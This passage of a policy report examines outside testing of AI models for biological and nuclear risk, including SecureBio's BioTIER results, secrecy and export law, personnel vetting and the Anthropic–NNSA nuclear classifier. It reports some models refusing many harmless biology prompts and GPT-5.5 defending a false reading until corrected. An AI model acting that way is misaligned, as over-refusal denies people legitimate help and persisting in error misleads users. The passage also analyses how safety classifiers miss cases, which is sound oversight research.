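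Questioning a model directly can also reveal things that test scores miss. For the GPT-5.5 assessment, three SecureBio scientists with doctorates and a combined 36 years of laboratory experience spent about 22 hours manually questioning two versions. In one session, the model received a set of samples and a research aim, and proposed a series of experiments that largely matched a real, unpublished follow-up study. The model could not have found this answer by searching the web, and only someone who knew about the study could have recognised how good it was.

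The scientists also caught the model misreading a published paper and defending its false conclusion until one of them pointed out the mistake. A student might have believed it. On dangerous subjects, the model often refused to give practical details but offered broad direction or search terms. SecureBio judged that this probably limits the help a novice gets but may still be useful to an experienced scientist, who can fill in the rest. An automated system that sorted replies into refusals and answers would miss this difference.

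SecureBio's experts reached a similar view of the next model. Their *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* found that a railfree version gave experts meaningful help with dual-use tasks but still needed human input because its judgement and perspective were limited.

These are the impressions of a few people, and nobody checked them with blind marking, as Amazon and Nemesys Insights did for their attack plans. Virologists' judgement is also less reliable outside the few viruses they have worked on. As models improve, experts will probably be more useful for choosing questions than for competing with the model to answer them.

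### BioTIER and the line between safe and dangerous

A high virology score doesn't settle which questions a model should refuse. SecureBio's test for this is BioTIER (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026), a set of 542 prompts. Fifteen experts with doctorates wrote them by hand, and a prompt was included only if the reviewers agreed on it after three rounds.

The prompts fall into three tiers. "Catastrophe Avoidance" has 249 prompts on the narrowest and most dangerous subjects, which a model should refuse for all ordinary users. "Biomedical DURC" (dual-use research of concern) has 149 prompts on riskier research methods, which Marshall and colleagues would let verified scientists ask about but not the general public. "Related Biology" has 144 harmless prompts, many on subjects close to dangerous ones, and a model should answer them all. Without the harmless tier, a model could get full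 marks by refusing everything.

In tests of 52 models, DeepSeek-V3.1 refused the smallest share of dangerous prompts (5.6%) and Claude Sonnet 4.6 the largest (96.4%). But Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered only 76.3% of the harmless prompts, the lowest share of any model. Most of its mistakes were on questions near the boundary between harmless and dangerous. After its limited release in June 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol answered 99% of the harmless prompts but refused only 66% of the dangerous ones.

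In BioTIER, a model fails if it gives a substantive answer to a dangerous prompt, even if the answer is wrong and would ruin the attacker's experiment. Each test is a single message, with no jailbreaks and no long conversation in which a user keeps pressing for an answer. AI models do most of the marking. Sorting prompts into tiers takes judgement, and Marshall and colleagues accept that experts could disagree about where some prompts belong.

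### The case for outsiders

An outsider can compare companies, which a specialist on one company's payroll can rarely do well. Most of the 52 models answered every prompt on one of BioTIER's most dangerous themes. The same theme accounted for 42–45% of the dangerous prompts that the four most cautious models wrongly answered. A developer that tested only its own model might have found the gap, but wouldn't have known that nearly everyone shared it. Marshall and colleagues kept the theme's name out of their paper.

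Outsiders can also keep testing after release, when they no longer need the developer's permission. Repeated tests by SecureBio found changes in three models that would make a safety report published at launch out of date. In July 2026, SecureBio repeated BioTIER on four models, weeks after first testing them. Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusals of dangerous prompts had risen from 45.5% to 73.5%, while GPT-5.5's had fallen from 67.2% to 52.3%. SecureBio now repeats the test regularly. Its *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) reports that the share of harmless prompts Claude Opus 5.5 answered rose from 37.3% to 56.7% in one week, with almost no change in its refusals of dangerous ones.

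Outside experts help because a team that has built a test tends to trust it. The Frontier Model Forum says that outsiders who repeat a developer's tests often find errors in how the developer ran them, or unrecognised biases in the scoring. Since the forum represents the developers, it has little reason to exaggerate this. It distinguishes such repeat testing from work in which the outsider uses different methods, as SecureBio does. A conclusion is more credible when two different methods support it.

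A more practical advantage of outside experts is the range of tests they can provide. OpenAI also used an evaluation by another outside organisation, Sequitur Research, which tested how much of a simulated laboratory workflow GPT-6.2 Astra could carry out alone, using harmless organisms as stand-ins. A company could hire people to build every test of this kind, but most of those people would be idle between models.

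Outside testing is also easier to believe. Rumman Chowdhury, head of the evaluation group Humane Intelligence, criticised the standard practice in which "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves", according to Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations*. SecureBio's public account of the 2.1% result is more convincing than a statement from OpenAI that its safeguards had passed. However, OpenAI chose who could test the model, which makes the account less convincing than it would otherwise be.

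### Short windows and controlled access

SecureBio had access to GPT-5.5 for eight days, from 2 to 9 April 2026. With GPT-6.2 Astra, it had four days before its preliminary findings and two more weeks before its final report. That is long enough to run existing tests, but not to organise something like the Amazon study, which had 527 participants. Tests have also become more laborious. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) notes that many evaluations used to treat a model like a chatbot. Some of SecureBio's newer tests instead give an agent software tools and a task with many steps.

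The developer also decides which versions of a model an outsider can test, which can determine what the outsider is able to conclude. Both versions of GPT-5.5 that SecureBio received had their biological filters off but still refused many questions, so two of the three scientists struggled to find out how much the model knew about the viruses they had studied. Because the filters were off, SecureBio also couldn't say how often the finished product would refuse. It needed a version with fewer safeguards to test the model's knowledge and one with more to measure refusals. By June it had a railfree version of GPT-5.6 Sol, and for GPT-6.2 Astra it had the full range of versions.

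Access has also varied between models for other testers. OpenAI said in a survey answer, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), that outside assessors of its o3 model received early versions and the final launch candidates. But a former OpenAI policy chief who founded an institute for AI auditing thinks the usual access is far too limited. Level 1, the lowest level on the institute's proposed scale of assurance, resembles the outside testing that companies already allow, according to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026).

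Confidentiality affects when findings are published as well as what they include. SecureBio posted its account of GPT-6.2 Astra on 2 December, 15 days after the model's public release. OpenAI had the findings in time to act on them, but early users had to rely on what OpenAI chose to tell them. Outsiders who hold dangerous questions and answers could also leak them. The tests themselves can go wrong too. In August 2026 OpenAI disclosed that a configuration mistake at Irregular, one of its outside cybersecurity testers, had let models reach the public internet during a test that should have been isolated.

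### AEF-1 and SecureBio's own rules

Readers of an outside assessment need to know who did it, who paid and what the testers could see. *Audit Cards* (2025), a review of published AI evaluations, found that most left out the testers' backgrounds, their conflicts of interest and the access they had. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of outside testing organisations, has since produced AEF-1, a standard that deals with these gaps. SecureBio helped write it.

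In applying the standard, SecureBio asks for model versions without safety filters or safety training and says publicly if its access was inadequate. It sometimes accepts payment for the cost of a test, but never on condition of a particular result, and it discloses whether it was paid. It chooses its own methods and writes its own conclusions. The developer sees the report before publication and can point out business secrets, but has no right to remove embarrassing results. SecureBio itself removes dangerous details, using BioTIER's two upper tiers as a guide or consulting academics, civil society and governments. It must then say whether the missing material affects its conclusions.

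SecureBio adds rules to stop companies from training their models to pass its tests. It forbids them to train on its questions and gives them only overall scores, so that they can't work on individual answers. It also keeps some questions private and compares the results with those on questions that others have seen. If a model did much better on the questions others had seen, SecureBio would suspect that it had been trained to pass. The comparison could also expose a developer that patched a fault just well enough to satisfy SecureBio's usual questions. SecureBio publishes its own report alongside the company's where it can, partly so that the company can't quote its findings out of context.

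These rules are hard to reconcile with OpenAI's published contract terms, which treat anything an unreleased model produces as confidential and require approval before a tester publishes. OpenAI and a tester could disagree about whether a bad result was a business secret. The 2.1% figure was published, so OpenAI evidently didn't block it, but it is easier for OpenAI to allow publication of a problem it has already fixed than one it has decided not to fix.

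AEF-1 also relies on evaluators to check their own compliance. SecureBio reviewed its own GPT-6.2 Astra assessment against the standard, which is a milder form of the self-grading that Chowdhury complained about. Several AI firms also helped fund SecureBio's development of BioTIER. Marshall and colleagues disclosed the funding and said that the firms had no role in writing the prompts or analysing the results. Even so, an evaluator that depends on developers for both access and income has a reason to stay on good terms with them.

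Tech Policy Press' *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI* proposes that the leading companies pay into a common fund. The Frontier Model Forum would start the fund by convening the founding members and providing the first money. An evaluator would then depend less on any one company's goodwill, but would still need that company's permission to test a model before release.

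## Who may hold the knowledge: secrecy law, export rules and vetting

US law controls who may hold nuclear secrets, so a developer can let an expert test its model but can't authorise anyone to share those secrets. Export rules also limit the technical information a company may show to foreign staff. The law is much looser for biology and chemistry, where developers mostly decide for themselves whom to trust.

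### Restricted Data

Restricted Data is the US legal category for secret nuclear information. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Introduction* to the nuclear secrecy rules defines it as all data on designing, making or using atomic weapons, on producing special nuclear material (chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium), and on using that material to generate energy, except data that the government has declassified or moved to another category. Most government information becomes secret only when an official decides it needs protection, but the Energy Department presumes that anything new that fits the Restricted Data definition is secret until its Office of Classification has ruled on it.

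The Code of Federal Regulations' *Determining if Information is RD, FRD, or TFNI* (the initials stand for Restricted Data and two related categories) narrows the definition, which, read literally, would cover part of a physics degree. Officials presume that basic physics, chemistry, biology and medicine are unclassified, as are general descriptions of how to produce nuclear material, while detailed weapon designs and the critical steps in production are classified. They then ask, among other things, whether the information would help terrorists and whether it is already so well known that classifying it would undermine the classification system's credibility. If they still have significant doubt about whether to classify the information, they must not classify it.

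A company can fall under these rules without ever having worked for the government. The Energy Department may classify information that a private person or firm produced on its own, but only the Secretary of Energy or the deputy can make that decision, and only in writing. The department must then announce the decision publicly, though it needn't give details. The rules also apply to any person or corporation that generates information that might be Restricted Data. That wording would cover an AI developer whose model worked out a weapon detail, even if nobody at the company had ever seen classified information.

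*AI "Born Secret"?*, by the Princeton researchers Zhang and Henderson, argues that a model that gives out instructions for a nuclear bomb may well be communicating Restricted Data, even if it only combined public sources. It adds that the weights of an open model might themselves be secret if users could extract the information from them. The paper's main precedent is a 1979 case in which the government sued to stop a magazine, The Progressive, from printing an article on the hydrogen bomb that Howard Morland had pieced together from interviews and public material. A judge temporarily blocked publication, but the government dropped the case later that year after a newspaper printed similar information, and the magazine ran the article. No higher court ruled on whether the government had been right.

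Zhang and Henderson describe such information as classified from the moment of its creation, whoever creates it. That seems too automatic for new private information, because the Secretary or deputy has to sign a decision to classify it. The signature doesn't matter if a model's answer matches something the government has already classified, because the government's version stays secret however the model arrived at the answer.

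A member of the public who communicates Restricted Data commits a crime only if they intend harm to the United States or have reason to expect it. Zhang and Henderson point out that developers have publicly warned about nuclear risks from their own models, which would make it harder for the developers to claim they had no reason to expect harm.

There is no equivalent of Restricted Data for germs or poisons. The government can classify its own research on them, but a private virologist who discovers something dangerous usually has no legal duty to keep it secret.

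### What a former weapons scientist may say

The government gives people access to secrets by granting them security clearances after a background investigation. The Energy Department's highest clearance is called Q. In training slides, the Department of Energy (2014) defines an authorised person as someone who has both a clearance and a need to know the particular information.

A physicist who leaves a weapons laboratory for an AI company normally loses the clearance, because it came with the job, but the duty of secrecy remains. The Atomic Energy Act makes it a crime for current and former government employees and contractors to knowingly pass Restricted Data to an unauthorised person. Prosecutors don't have to show that the former employee expected any harm, as they would with a member of the public. Even if some of the physicist's new colleagues hold clearances, they probably have no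 need to know the information, and the company's ordinary computers are not approved for secrets.

Suppose a developer asks such a physicist to mark the answers that a model without safeguards gave to 20 nuclear questions. Nineteen answers contain textbook physics, but the twentieth includes a number that matches a still-secret figure the physicist learned at the laboratory. The engineer running the test asks whether that answer is right.

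The Code of Federal Regulations' *Management of Restricted Data (RD), Formerly Restricted Data (FRD)* forbids physicists and others with access to nuclear secrets from confirming the accuracy of secret information that appears in the open literature, or saying whether it is classified. Such confirmation would tell someone who had found ten conflicting figures online which one to believe. The ban still applies after a leak, because a leak doesn't automatically declassify the information. The Department of Energy may consider declassifying it if the disclosure is authoritative enough.

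If the figure were wrong, the physicist couldn't say that either. The Department of Energy slides list "the design was a joke" among the things an employee must not say about a published weapon design, because saying a design won't work is also a comment on its accuracy.

Leaving only the twentieth answer unmarked would show the engineer exactly where the secret is. The Department of Energy's *"No Comment" Policy on Classified Information in the Open Literature* (2014) warns that selective silence can confirm classified information. In the training slides, an official who is asked about nuclear weapons in three countries answers "no" for the first two and "no comment" for the third, which reveals that the third has them. The department advises using the same general refusal for every question on the subject. The physicist should therefore have told the engineer before the test that certain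 topics were off limits, including the easy questions on them.

Pointing to part of a text can also count as a comment. Under the policy, an employee may send a colleague a link to an article with the note "FYI", but not with a note to look at paragraph 3. By that logic, the physicist probably couldn't highlight the figure in the transcript or ask the engineer to delete that one answer.

The policy may not apply here. The bulletin covers the department's own employees and contractors, and the current regulation covers people "with access" without mentioning former staff. An unreleased model's answer may not be "open literature" either, since the bulletin uses that term for material available to the public, though the slides define it more loosely, as information outside the federal government. A lawyer could use these gaps to argue that the policy doesn't apply, but the physicist would be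 unwise to rely on them, because confirming the figure could still break the Atomic Energy Act, which explicitly covers former employees and doesn't depend on where the figure appeared.

The developer has therefore hired someone who can recognise the most dangerous answer but can't say so. A nuclear engineer who has never held a clearance could freely mark all 20 answers, but would be guessing on the last one. The physicist can still write questions from declassified sources, judge whether a user is behaving suspiciously, and set rules that put whole subjects off limits whether or not the model's answers are correct. The developer needs the government to judge the twentieth answer, which may be one reason Anthropic built its nuclear classifier with the NNSA.

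### Foreign colleagues and deemed exports

Export rules depend on a person's nationality and immigration status. The United States has two main sets. The International Traffic in Arms Regulations cover military technology, including technical data on chemical and biological warfare agents. The Export Administration Regulations cover dual-use technology, such as some equipment for chemical plants.

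A company can break either set of rules without sending anything abroad. If an engineer in San Francisco shows controlled drawings to an Indian colleague on a work visa, the law treats this as an export to India, known as a deemed export. Whether the company needs a licence depends on the technology and the country. For dual-use technology the government looks at the colleague's most recent citizenship or permanent residence, and for military technology it looks at every nationality the colleague has held.

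Both sets of rules exempt published information. Models learn largely from public text, so most of what a tester reads on the screen is probably exempt. But a model might combine public facts into something nobody has published, and a specialist's private notes on where amateurs usually fail may not count as published either. It is unclear how regulators would treat these cases, so a cautious company might give the work only to people who don't count as foreign under the rules.

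OpenAI seems to have restricted at least one post to "US persons", a term that both sets of export rules define to include US citizens, permanent residents, refugees and people granted asylum. Cyber Daily's *5 years of experience required* (2026) reported that OpenAI's researcher on biological and chemical risks had to meet that definition. But OpenAI set no such condition in its advertisement for a biosafety red teaming specialist, who would also handle sensitive biological information.

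Anthropic says in its advertisement for a chemical weapons and explosives manager that it sponsors visas, though it can't secure one for every role and candidate. A British chemist with 20 years' experience at Porton Down, the UK's chemical and biological defence laboratory, could therefore apply to Anthropic but would need a green card for OpenAI's research post.

This doesn't show that Anthropic is careless. The passage on visas reads like standard text, and a US employer that sponsors a skilled worker usually has to tell the immigration authorities whether it needs an export licence to share its technology with that person. Anthropic could get a licence for a foreign chemist or keep them away from controlled data. OpenAI's condition is simpler to administer, but it excludes some good candidates in a field where there are few.

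Nationality is also a poor guide to whether someone can be trusted with a weapon. Deemed-export rules are meant to keep technology from foreign governments, and they don't prevent a resentful American from misusing it.

### The anthrax letters

A weapons specialist at an AI company may have both the skill to act on dangerous advice and access to a model that will give it. Most experts know one field well but would get stuck in others, and such a model could help them there. They would still need materials and a laboratory, which AI companies generally don't provide.

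In autumn 2001, someone posted letters containing anthrax spores to news organisations and two US senators. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. The FBI eventually concluded that Bruce Ivins, who worked on anthrax vaccines at the US Army's infectious disease laboratory in Maryland, had sent the letters alone. Ivins had helped the FBI with the evidence early in the investigation. He died by suicide in July 2008, as prosecutors were preparing to charge him, so no court tested the case.

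The FBI based part of its case on unusual mutations in some of the spores from the letters. Investigators collected more than 1,000 samples of the same strain from laboratories and found the same four mutations together in only eight. They traced all eight to a flask in Ivins's care. Many other people had access to the flask or samples from it, so the FBI also relied on evidence such as Ivins's unusually late hours in the laboratory before the letters went out.

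In 2011 a committee of the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, published a review of the FBI's laboratory work. The committee found that the genetic evidence was consistent with the spores having come from the flask but did not prove it. The same mutations might have arisen separately in another batch, and the committee thought the FBI hadn't explored this possibility rigorously enough. It concluded that science alone could not settle the origin of the spores. It didn't assess the rest of the evidence, or whether Ivins was guilty.

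The attacker still seems likely to have been an insider of some kind, because laboratories used the strain for research. If the FBI was right about Ivins, the Army had trusted the attacker with anthrax for two decades. A panel of behavioural experts, which accepted the FBI's conclusion, later studied his medical records and found that his psychiatric history should have kept him from getting a clearance. The Army could have seen much of that history if it had asked for the records.

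### The FBI's check on people who handle pathogens

In 2002, the year after the anthrax letters, Congress passed the Bioterrorism Act. The act set up an FBI check on people who want to work with "select agents", according to the Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General's *Inspection of the FBI's Security Risk Assessment Program* (2005). Select agents are pathogens and toxins that the government lists as especially dangerous, including anthrax and the Ebola virus.

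To start the process, the laboratory must be registered with the government and confirm that the candidate has a legitimate need for access. The candidate then sends a form and fingerprints to the FBI. According to the FBI's *Bioterrorism Risk Assessment Group (BRAG) Security Risk Assessment (SRA) Overview* (2024), analysts search criminal, immigration and terrorism databases, military and veterans' mental health records, court websites and the FBI's classified files. They decide whether the candidate is a "restricted person" and pass the result to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention or the Department of Agriculture, which grants or denies access.

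The law sets most of the grounds for refusal. They include:

- an indictment or conviction for a crime punishable by more than a year in prison
- unlawful drug use, which for marijuana means any use in the past year, even in states that allow it
- commitment to a mental institution
- a dishonourable discharge from the armed forces
- citizenship of a country that the US government lists as a sponsor of terrorism, unless the person is a permanent resident

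Other foreign nationals can pass, but the Federal Select Agent Program's *FAQ* says that they must be in the United States on a valid visa. A French virologist without a green card could therefore get permission to handle live Ebola virus, but couldn't take OpenAI's research post.

Approval lasts up to three years, and the FBI gets an automatic notice if an approved person is arrested during that time. A person who is refused can appeal within 180 days but stays barred during the appeal.

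By July 2024, the FBI had completed 88,536 checks and restricted 500 people, or about one in 177. The FBI doesn't say how many of them were planning harm, but judging by the grounds for restriction, most probably had a criminal record, a drug problem or the wrong immigration status. A scientist with a clean record and a secret grudge would pass. Ivins presumably did, since he kept working with anthrax until 2007.

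For the most dangerous agents on the list, the laboratory must also assess whether a person is suitable. The Federal Select Agent Program's *Suitability Assessment Program Guidance* suggests checking work history, references, qualifications and criminal records, and perhaps interviewing the candidate. Unlike the FBI, which applies fixed rules, a laboratory can weigh an old arrest against years of good work. For as long as staff have access, the laboratory must also give them a way to report worrying behaviour in themselves or colleagues, which might have caught Ivins if people had used it.

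### The Human Reliability Program

The Energy Department vets people much more extensively if they work with nuclear explosives or the largest quantities of weapons-grade material. The *Human Reliability Program* in the Code of Federal Regulations sets out the process.

Before vetting begins, a manager must analyse the risk of the job. If locks, procedures or other controls could make the job safe enough without the programme, the manager must use them where practicable. For the remaining posts, a candidate needs a Q clearance and must sign waivers letting the department collect medical and personal information.

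The candidate then goes through several reviews. A supervisor looks for signs of unreliability, including deceit, money troubles, uncontrolled anger and difficulty coping with stress. A doctor does a medical assessment, and a psychologist gives the candidate a written test and an interview. The candidate also takes drug and alcohol tests, and anyone who has used a hallucinogen in the past five years is disqualified. A management official weighs the results, and a security specialist reviews the candidate's personnel security file. Some posts also require a counterintelligence evaluation, which can include a lie-detector test, but the Department of Energy's *What Is the HRP?* says this is no longer a general requirement. A certifying official makes the final decision and must resolve any doubt against the candidate.

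All of this happens again every year except the written psychological test, which is compulsory only every third year. Random drug and alcohol tests continue, and employees must report for them within two hours of being notified. Anyone off sick for five days in a row must see the programme's medical staff before returning to normal duties. Employees must also report worrying behaviour by colleagues. A supervisor who doubts someone's reliability must take them off sensitive work immediately, but the removal is precautionary and isn't in itself a reason to stop their pay.

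The programme mainly protects weapons and material. Someone who knows how a weapon works but never goes near one may need only a security clearance. That makes the programme an imperfect template for AI companies, where the danger comes from what people know and what they can ask a model.

The regulations for the Human Reliability Program and nuclear secrecy may also expire in July 2031. A Department of Energy (2026) rule, issued in May 2026 and due to take effect that July, would end them then unless the Secretary extended them. The Atomic Energy Act itself would stay in force.

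### What AI developers disclose

Developers have published much less about how they vet people. OpenAI says in its advertisement for the biosafety red teaming specialist that it runs background checks in line with the law and will consider applicants with arrest or conviction records. Anthropic doesn't mention a background check or a clearance in its advertisement for the chemical weapons and explosives manager.

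| | FBI pathogen check | Human Reliability Program | OpenAI and Anthropic advertisements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | A health or agriculture agency | An Energy Department official | The company |
| Criminal record | Serious charges and convictions disqualify | Considered in the clearance and reviews | OpenAI considers applicants with records; Anthropic doesn't mention it |
| Mental health | Commitment to an institution disqualifies | Medical assessment every year | Not mentioned |
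| Drugs | Unlawful use disqualifies | Random tests at least once a year | Not mentioned |
| Foreign nationals | Most are eligible with a valid visa | Normally excluded, because of the Q clearance | One OpenAI post was limited to US persons; Anthropic sponsors visas |
| Repeat checks | Every three years, with arrest notices in between | Every year | Not mentioned |

The companies may well do more to check their staff than their job advertisements suggest. A developer has good reason not to tell dishonest applicants what it looks for, and advertisements rarely describe how a company monitors its staff. But outsiders cannot tell whether the people who grade answers about nerve agents from a model without safeguards were vetted more closely than other staff, such as web designers.

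Private employers can't use all of the government's vetting methods. Federal law stops most of them from using lie detectors, and disability law limits the medical questions they can ask. California law generally protects employees who use cannabis in their own time, but the FBI's check would bar them from working in a pathogen laboratory.

Even less is public about how contractors are vetted. The published terms for outside experts mostly cover confidentiality. OpenAI's advertisement for the specialist who will review bounty applications doesn't mention checking applicants' backgrounds. Vetting matters more for testers who get an unguarded model than for bounty hunters, because a consultant with that access for a week could do as much damage as an employee. It would make more sense to vet people by which model they can use than by who employs them.

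### Why most alarms would be false

Stricter screening would help less than one might expect because traitors are so rare. Suppose a test for disloyalty catches 90% of people who are planning harm and wrongly flags 5% of everyone else, which is probably better than any interview or questionnaire could do. If 10,000 specialists took the test and one of them was planning an attack, it would wrongly flag about 500 people and have a 10% chance of missing the attacker.

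The test has a 90% chance of catching the plotter. It also flags 5% of the other 9,999, or about 500 innocent people. A flagged person therefore has only about a 1 in 560 chance of being the plotter. For even half of the alarms to be real, the test could flag at most about one innocent person in 11,000.

If everyone who was flagged took a second test that was just as accurate, and its errors were unrelated to those of the first, only about 25 innocent people would still be flagged. The chance that the plotter was still flagged would drop to 81%. But two tests are often wrong about the same people. An anxious person may do badly in both an interview and a lie-detector test, and a calm liar may pass both.

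An AI company has far fewer specialists. If it tested 50 of them, it would wrongly flag two or three, and at the same rate of treachery there would be only a 0.5% chance that the 50 included a plotter. If it dismissed everyone flagged, it would lose about one specialist in 20, and replacements are hard to find.

False alarms also hurt the people accused. Before the FBI settled on Ivins, it spent years investigating another scientist, Steven Hatfill, whom the attorney general publicly called a "person of interest". Hatfill was innocent, and in 2008 the government agreed to a settlement worth about $5.8 million.

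Under the Human Reliability Program, a supervisor can take someone off sensitive work without accusing them of anything, so a false alarm does less harm. A developer could likewise suspend a specialist's access to the unguarded model while it looks into a concern. It could also follow the programme in controlling the job before vetting the person, for example by recording every question that testers put to an unguarded model and requiring a second person to approve sessions on the most dangerous subjects. Neither measure requires anyone to guess who is disloyal. However, the second person would have to know enough to recognise a bad question, and many companies may have only one specialist in the subject.

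## Testing with governments

Government staff with security clearances can compare a model's output with Restricted Data inside a secure facility, then give the developer advice that contains no secrets. The best-documented case began in April 2024, when staff from the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) started testing Claude.

### A year in a secure setting

The public first heard about the work about seven months later, from Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info*. The testers had begun by looking for ways someone could misuse Claude 3 Sonnet to develop nuclear weapons. Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June, and the NNSA's pilot programme then tested that model until February 2025. Government testers, like private evaluators, have to deal with developers replacing a model during testing.

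Anthropic believed that nobody had used a leading AI model in a top secret environment before. In that setting, nuclear experts could include secret information in a question or check an answer against a secret figure. Most of Anthropic's engineers presumably could not read the sessions. They had to rely on what the NNSA could lawfully tell them.

Anthropic withheld the findings because of their sensitivity, so outsiders don't know whether the testers got anything dangerous from Claude. The company's later decision to build a safeguard could suggest that they did, but a cautious company might have built one anyway.

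Since biology has no equivalent of Restricted Data, the case for using a government tester is stronger for nuclear weapons than for biological ones.

### Turning secrets into warning signs

After about a year of testing, NNSA staff drew up a list of risk indicators for their joint work with Anthropic. These are signs that a conversation is about developing a nuclear weapon rather than about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. According to Anthropic, NNSA staff wrote the list at a classification level that allowed them to share it with the company. With such a list, a company can know what to watch for without learning the secrets behind it.

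Some knowledge probably gets lost in this step. If a conversation is dangerous only because of one secret figure, the NNSA can't put that figure on the list, so the classifier would have to catch the conversation from its context, such as the user's other questions.

Anthropic's policy and safeguards teams then turned the list into a classifier. The ideal test would have been to run it on real conversations and have nuclear experts check the results. But Anthropic had to protect its users' data, and the NNSA had to protect its secrets, so they used invented conversations instead. The NNSA supplied example prompts, which Anthropic used to generate hundreds of test prompts, some concerning and some harmless. Anthropic ran the classifier on these and sent the results to the NNSA, which checked whether the scores matched the expected labels. Anthropic adjusted the classifier in response and repeated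 the cycle.

Neither side had to share confidential information, and another developer could use the same method for other secret subjects. However, the NNSA's advice shaped both the classifier and the test. A good score shows that the classifier learned what the NNSA wrote down, but it is much weaker evidence that the classifier would recognise questions as a real weapons programme would phrase them. Anthropic also improved the classifier between rounds, and it is unclear whether the final scores came from prompts it hadn't already used to make those improvements. SecureBio keeps some of its questions private to avoid this problem.

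### What the test scores mean

Anthropic announced the classifier on 21 August 2025, and Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) reported that it was 96% accurate in testing. Anthropic reported that it labelled 96.2% of the test prompts correctly, catching 94.8% of the concerning ones and flagging none of the harmless ones.

Anthropic didn't give the mix of prompts, but the three figures are enough to work it out. Since the classifier raised no false alarms, its only mistakes were the concerning prompts it missed. Those were 5.2% of the concerning prompts and 3.8% of all prompts:

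share of prompts that were concerning = 3.8 ÷ 5.2 ≈ 73%

Anthropic used more than 300 prompts, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. If there were exactly 300, about 220 were concerning and 80 harmless, and the classifier missed about 11 of the concerning ones.

Accuracy is a nearly useless measure on real traffic because almost every conversation is harmless. If one conversation in 10,000 were concerning, a classifier that never flagged anything would be 99.99% accurate.

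The absence of false alarms is good news, but 80 harmless prompts is a small test. A classifier that wrongly flags 3.7% of harmless conversations in the long run would still have about a 5% chance (0.963⁸⁰) of getting through all 80 without a mistake. By the usual statistical standard, the test can't exclude a false-alarm rate as high as 3.7%. The real rate is probably much lower, but estimating it more precisely would take a larger test.

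The difference matters because real misuse is rare. If the classifier screened a million conversations on nuclear subjects every month and 50 of them were concerning, it would catch about 47. The table shows the false alarms that reviewers would also have to read, allowing five minutes for each alarm.

| False-alarm rate | False alarms a month | Share of alarms that are real | Reading time a month |
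|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 100 | 32% | 12 hours |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 4.5% | 87 hours |
| 1% | 10,000 | 0.5% | 840 hours |
| 3.7% | 37,000 | 0.13% | 3,100 hours |

At the lowest rate, one analyst could read every flagged conversation in two days. At the highest rate, Anthropic would need about 19 full-time reviewers, and about one in 800 flagged conversations would be a real case. Tired reviewers who almost never see a real case might well miss one.

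All four rates are compatible with the published test. Ruling out a false-alarm rate above 0.1% with the same confidence would require testing the classifier on about 3,000 harmless prompts and getting no false alarms. Software could write the prompts in an afternoon, but someone at the NNSA would have to check the labels.

### What happened on real conversations

Anthropic ran the classifier on a percentage of Claude's traffic, as an experimental addition to its other safeguards. Events in the Middle East had put nuclear weapons in the news, and the classifier soon flagged some conversations that were only about the news. Anthropic's reviewers checked these with a second tool, which summarises several flagged conversations together. With the extra context, the tool correctly identified them as harmless.

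So the true false-alarm rate is above zero. Anthropic acknowledged that its invented prompts had been clear examples and that real conversations were "more complex and surprising". It still judged that the classifier performed well, but it did not publish how many alarms were real or false. With those counts, a reader could tell which row of the table is closest to the truth.

The only concerning conversations that Anthropic described came from some of its own red teamers, who typed deliberately alarming prompts during routine tests without knowing that the classifier was running. The classifier caught them. This was a fairer test than the one with the NNSA, because nobody had written the prompts to test the classifier. But someone who really wanted a bomb would have a reason to sound innocent, unlike a red teamer trying to provoke a model.

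The limited rollout also lowers the detection rate. Anthropic didn't say what percentage of traffic the classifier covered. If it was 20%, the classifier would have caught about 19% of all concerning conversations, even if it worked as well as in the test. Anthropic may have extended coverage since then.

### Khlaaf and West's objections

Four months before the announcement, Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a policy research organisation, published a broad critique of this way of establishing safety. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) mainly concerns military uses of AI, but several of its objections also apply to the nuclear work.

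Khlaaf and West complain that AI companies have borrowed the term "red teaming" and emptied it of meaning. In cybersecurity, a red team stages a realistic attack to find out whether an organisation can detect it and respond. In AI, testers usually just probe a model for harmful answers, and engineers then patch the safeguards. Khlaaf and West argue that these safeguards have repeatedly proved brittle. The incident with Anthropic's unwitting red teamers was closer to the cybersecurity meaning, though it happened by accident. The NNSA's long examination of the model may also have been more thorough than the testing they criticise, but Anthropic has published too little about it for anyone to judge.

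Khlaaf and West's most convincing warning is that company secrets and military classification together shield AI systems from independent scrutiny. In the nuclear case, outsiders can't see the indicators, the test prompts or the testers' findings. Some of this secrecy is unavoidable, because publishing the indicators would help people evade them. But the government could ask people with security clearances who had no part in the project to review the classifier and publish a short verdict. Anthropic and the NNSA didn't mention any such review.

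They also object to companies deciding how much risk is acceptable. They cite Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who helped found modern risk analysis and thought that in a democracy technologists should measure risks and leave the decision to others. Anthropic wrote that its classifier "appears to strike the right balance" between caution and permissiveness, but no public body had settled what the right balance was.

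Khlaaf and West contrast this with the four-level scale that engineers use for critical safety systems. A system at the highest level may fail at most once in 10,000 times that it is needed, while one at the lowest may fail between 1% and 10% of the time. The nuclear classifier missed 5.2% of the concerning prompts, which would put it at the lowest level. The comparison is rough, because a user whose conversation was missed would still need fissile material, and the model might refuse to help. Still, an engineer would want to know how many such barriers there are and whether they tend to fail together.

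### The order to stop working with Anthropic

Axios first reported on the nuclear testing after the 2024 presidential election and noted that such partnerships might not survive the change of government. This one was still in place seven months after the inauguration, but it later ran into a dispute unrelated to nuclear safeguards.

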